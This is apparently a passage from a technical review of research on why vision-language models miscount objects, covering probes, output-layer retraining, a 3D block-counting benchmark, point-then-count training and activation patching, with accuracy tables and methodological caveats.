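The team trained linear probes on the five of the seven models that write their answers. Each probe took as input either the averaged output of the vision encoder or one of several summaries of the tokens at a language-model layer, including the state at the answer position. In LLaVA-OneVision, a probe on the answer position after the last layer was almost perfect, while the model's own output layer was about 30 points less accurate from the same state. The other four models showed a similar pattern, and the team concludes that the output layer is the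 main source of error.

PaliGemma 2 is another example of why a low probe score on the encoder isn't evidence that the information is missing. The probe on its encoder's output scored 51%, while probes inside its language model reached 99%.

The near-perfect scores at the last layer may be too high, though. There are 729 layouts, and each appears 24 times in different shapes and colours. Unless the team kept all 24 versions of each layout on the same side of the train-test split, the probe was trained on most of the test layouts and could have memorised the count for each.

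Retraining the output layer is a stricter test because the team used new layouts. The output layer gives each number word k the score

s_k = w_k · h

where h is the final state at the answer position and w_k is the layer's row of weights for that word. Training changes only the rows, so it amounts to training a linear probe whose labels are the model's own words. Since h never changes, the team computed it once for every image and reused it, which cut the training time by a factor of up to 95. The 4,860 training drawings showed white shapes and coloured plus signs, and none of these combinations appeared in the test.

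For photographs, the team retrained the output layer from its original state on 3,000 images, 300 for each count from zero to nine, and tested it on 480 images with two to nine objects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Drawings, before | Drawings, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 70.5 |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7 | 66.6 | 46.3 | 51.0 |
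| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5 | 81.1 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9 | 89.3 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7 | 80.1 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| Average | 61.0 | 78.1 | 57.8 | 62.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 21 points was for InternVL3 on drawings. On average, training removed about 44% of the errors on drawings but only about 11% of those on photographs. In Qwen2-VL, the gain on photographs was about 14 more correct answers. Alghisi and colleagues attribute the difference to more complicated scenes and to some kinds of object being rare in the training photographs. Another possible explanation is that the final state often lacks the right total for a photograph, in which case no output layer could recover it. They ran their probes only on drawings, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The second is plausible because Khoshnoodi and Bargal's probe on real exercise videos was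 still off by about three repetitions.

The separate training runs also don't show whether the repair carries over, because the team didn't take an output layer trained on drawings and test it on photographs.

Training did not remove one bias, even on drawings. Before training, the writing models counted nine shapes more accurately than six, seven or eight. This seems to come from listing the possible answers in the question, because without the list accuracy fell steadily as the number of shapes rose. After training, the models still counted nine more accurately than the numbers just below it. The team concludes that the bias arises before the output layer.

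### Coloured blocks in three dimensions

A much harder counting test, released in October 2026, uses solid objects made of 10 to 15 joined cubes in 4 to 12 colours. A model sees each object from two opposite sides and must count the cubes of each colour. An answer is correct only if the counts for all twelve colours in the palette are right, including zeros for absent colours, so always giving the same answer scores 1%. People answered 28 of 30 correctly (93.3%). The best of 16 models, Gemma4-31B, scored 7.2%, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.0%.

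Strict scoring doesn't account for most of the gap. When a colour was present, the 12 open models gave its exact count only 32.5% of the time, and they overcounted far more often than they undercounted. The researchers suggest that the models may count a cube twice if it is visible from both sides, but didn't test this.

They tested whether the three-dimensional view matters by drawing the same cubes as separate flat tiles in a single image. Qwen3.5-27B got 52.4% of these answers fully right. Of its 238 wrong answers over five runs, 187 were wrong only in calling one gold tile yellow. The model can therefore keep count of a dozen tiles in many colours when all of them are visible. The flat version removes hidden surfaces, the need to combine two views and the original layout at once, so we can't tell from this test which of these causes the errors on the three-dimensional version.

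### What the block probes could read

The researchers first tested whether the encoder's output contains the counts by averaging the patch vectors of each view and training probes on the averages. They used five-fold cross-validation on the 100 test objects, training each probe on 80 and testing it on the other 20. Across 14 encoders, the probes got every colour right for at most 3.5% of objects, so the encoders seemed to be at fault.

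They then generated 800 new objects for training and used an *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each patch vector instead of averaging them equally. On the 100 test objects, it got every colour right for 61.7% with Qwen3.5-27B's encoder and 44.7% with Gemma4-31B's. On the output of Qwen's connector, it reached 65.0%, so the counts were no harder to read there.

The low scores have at least two likely causes. Eighty objects are very few for a probe that takes in about a thousand numbers per view. The attention probe's score was still rising when the training set grew from 200 to 800 objects, so even 65.0% may be an underestimate. Averaging the patch vectors may also have made the counts harder to read.

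The all-or-nothing score exaggerates both problems. If a probe gets each of the twelve numbers right 75% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all twelve right for only 0.75¹² = 3% of objects. At 96.5% per number, it gets all twelve right for 65%. The early probes may have recovered much of the colour information even though they scored close to zero.

### Training only the language model

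The researchers next trained Qwen3.5-27B's language model on the 800 generated objects, using LoRA on its attention and feed-forward matrices. They left the encoder, connector and output layer unchanged. Accuracy rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. As in Sophon, the frozen encoder and connector evidently passed on enough information for the language model to get most answers right. Accuracy was still about 25 points below the human score. The training objects also came from the same generator as the test objects.

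*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) found something similar with questions about diagrams. Training the language model alone improved accuracy on every kind of question, including node counting. Training the encoder as well helped most with questions that involve several elements of a diagram, but it didn't improve node counting.

### Counts that the model doesn't use elsewhere

If the block training had taught Qwen3.5-27B to work out how many cubes of each colour an object has, the model should also have become good at naming the most common colour, or colours if there is a tie. The researchers tested this by asking the trained model that question and giving it either the two views, its own earlier counts as text with no images, or the true counts as text.

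| What the model received | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| The two views | 35.0 |
| Its own counts as text | 74.2 |
| The true counts as text | 99.0 |

The model's counting errors explain only part of its low score on images. For objects whose colours it had counted perfectly, it named the most common colours correctly 40.8% of the time from the images, compared with 99.4% from its own counts in text. Its answers from the images matched its own counts for 23.8% of objects before training and 36.8% after. Training did help somewhat with other questions, raising accuracy at saying how many colours an object has by 24.4 points, to 69.6%.

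The researchers conclude that a model can recover a property without using it consistently. Their experiments don't show why. One possible reason is that listing the counts requires less work at once than naming the most common colour. When the model lists its counts, it writes them one at a time and can look back at the image before each number. To name the most common colour directly, it must have all the totals ready before it answers. If this is the reason, the training taught it to produce each number when asked, without building a set of totals that other questions could draw on. The researchers could test this conjecture by asking the trained model to write its counts before naming the colour, with the images still in view.

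### Pointing before counting

In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), all of whom had worked on the output-layer study, compared two ways of training a model to count. In *direct counting*, the model learns to answer with only the number. In *point-then-count*, it writes the coordinates of every object, row by row from the top left, before giving the number. Both methods used the same images and LoRA settings. LoRA made small updates to the attention matrices in the language model and vision encoder, and to the connector in models that have a separate one.

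The training drawings followed the design of the earlier study, with one to nine shapes. On new shapes and layouts within that range, direct counting reached 93.0% to 99.8% across four models, and pointing reached at least 99.8% in every model. The team also trained the models on photographs of up to ten objects on floors and tables. With photographs, direct counting reached 69.1% to 74.5% and pointing reached 76.2% to 81.9%.

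The difference was larger on images with more objects than the models had seen in training. The table gives accuracy in percent on drawings of 10 to 18 shapes and photographs of 11 to 20 objects. In the last column, the pointing model's answer is taken to be the number of coordinates it gives, not the number it writes.

| Images | Model | Untrained | Direct counting | Point-then-count | Counting the points |
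|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.64 | 31.66 | 19.52 | 81.65 |
| Drawings | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.94 | 31.88 | 46.54 | 94.78 |
| Drawings | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 19.22 | 31.06 | 72.38 | 92.11 |
| Drawings | InternVL3.5-8B | 46.35 | 45.38 | 97.33 | 98.05 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.35 | 2.15 | 0.98 | 31.18 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.47 | 8.82 | 25.68 | 33.53 |
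| Photographs | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 1.76 | 12.55 | 15.69 | 16.27 |
| Photographs | InternVL3.5-8B | 8.24 | 18.82 | 25.88 | 30.98 |

Direct counting barely carried over to larger numbers. Models that scored 93% or more on up to nine shapes got fewer than half of the larger drawings right, and training did not improve InternVL3.5's score on those drawings. Pointing carried over much better on drawings, but on photographs even the best result was only about one in three correct.

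The small Qwen model often marked every object correctly and still reported the wrong total. On 76% of the larger drawings, it pointed to every shape and to nothing else, listing the points in plain text. Yet its written number matched the number of points it had listed on only 21% of the drawings. Pang and colleagues' Go-board model failed in a similar way beyond 49 stones, where a probe could still find every stone.

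The method generalises only if the points contain real positions. When the team trained the models to write an "X" for each object instead of its coordinates, the models still scored above 97% on one to nine shapes, but accuracy on larger drawings fell by 60 to 91 percentage points. The baseline must be counting the points, because these falls are larger than some models' accuracy with written numbers. Writing a position probably helps the model keep track of which objects it has already counted, whereas identical marks give it nothing to check against. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often kept writing "X" without stopping.

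Once a model has written the coordinates, the image hardly affects its count. When the team gave the models the correct coordinates with a black image, accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. Removing one coordinate from the list lowered accuracy by more than 81 points, even though the object was still visible in the image. A pointing model therefore gets its total from the coordinates it wrote, and doesn't count objects it missed while pointing.

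Asking a model to point without training it to doesn't work as well. Three of the four models became less accurate on one to nine shapes, and the fourth barely changed. Molmo, an open model whose developers had trained it to point, rose from 53.1% to 99.95%. Training with points didn't always protect the models from irrelevant shapes. InternVL3.5 and the larger Qwen model stayed almost perfect with up to nine irrelevant shapes in the picture, but the other two lost accuracy faster than their direct-counting versions.

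### When the image stops mattering

*Getting to the Point* patched activations in the trained models to find the layer at which the count leaves the visual tokens. It used 5,184 pairs of drawings that showed different numbers of the same kind of shape. At one layer at a time, it replaced the visual tokens' states for one drawing with those for the other, then checked how often the model still gave the first drawing's count.

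Swapping in the visual tokens from a second drawing at the early and middle layers almost always changed the model's answer, so the answer still depended on those tokens. In the final layers, the original answer almost always survived the swap, so by then the text tokens already held whatever the model needed from the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, this shift came at about layers 18 to 22, close to where Che and colleagues found the count moving to the answer position in the untrained model. The measure tracks only whether the original answer survives, and a changed answer needn't match the second drawing's count, so some of the early effect could be disruption from the swap.

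After training on direct counting, the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B was gradual and came at later layers for larger counts, whereas after training on pointing it came at about the same layer whatever the count. Alghisi and colleagues suggest that direct counting needs more layers for more objects and eventually runs out of them, which would explain its poor results above nine. They interpret the pointing result as a sign that the model gathers the count into a more stable form. A simpler possibility is that pointing divides the work into equal steps. The model only has to find the next object to write each coordinate, so the number of layers it needs doesn't depend on how many objects remain. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

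### Why a late repair helps counting but not Sophon

Training the output layer raised counting accuracy on drawings by 17 points on average. In Sophon, it recovered only a small part of the gain from training the whole language model. In both cases, a linear probe could read most of the answers from the final state, so missing information can't fully explain the errors.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast, but neither team tested any of them as the cause:

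- The counting models started much closer to the right answer. Before training, their answers on the drawings were off by an average of only 0.3 to 1.0 shapes, whereas the Sophon models were at chance. Retraining the output layer may only have had to adjust the boundaries between neighbouring numbers. The fact that El-Shangiti and colleagues could raise accuracy by steering and re-prompting, with no training at all, fits this idea.
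- The counting team used 4,860 drawings for a single kind of question, or 540 for each answer. Sophon's much smaller training set had to cover many kinds of question.
- A number word has one meaning in the counting task, while Sophon's answers depend on the kind of picture and question. One row of weights for "left" has to work for points on a line and points on a grid, and the best direction for one may not suit the other.
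- The methods weren't the same. The counting team retrained the whole output matrix for 50 passes through the data. Gazak and colleagues trained the last five layers with small LoRA updates.

The amount of training data would be the easiest to check. If training on several thousand examples of a single Sophon question let the output layer tell left from right, the original failure came from too little training data, and the contrast with counting would mostly disappear.

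The contrast may also be smaller than it looks, because output-layer training only partly repairs counting, removing about 44% of the errors on drawings. In *Getting to the Point*, direct-counting training that left the output layer unchanged removed between 69% and 99% of the errors on the same kind of drawing. The comparison is imperfect, since that study used newer models, updated the encoder too and didn't list the possible answers in its questions. But the block experiment also got a large gain without changing the output layer or the encoder. Changing the output layer's input seems to work better than changing the layer itself, for counts as well as for Sophon's points.

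A direct comparison would apply Gazak and colleagues' method to the counting drawings. It would train three copies of a model on the same images, updating only the layers before the last five in one copy, only the last five in another, and only the output layer in the third. Testing the copies on drawings of 10 to 18 shapes and on photographs would show which repair carries over.
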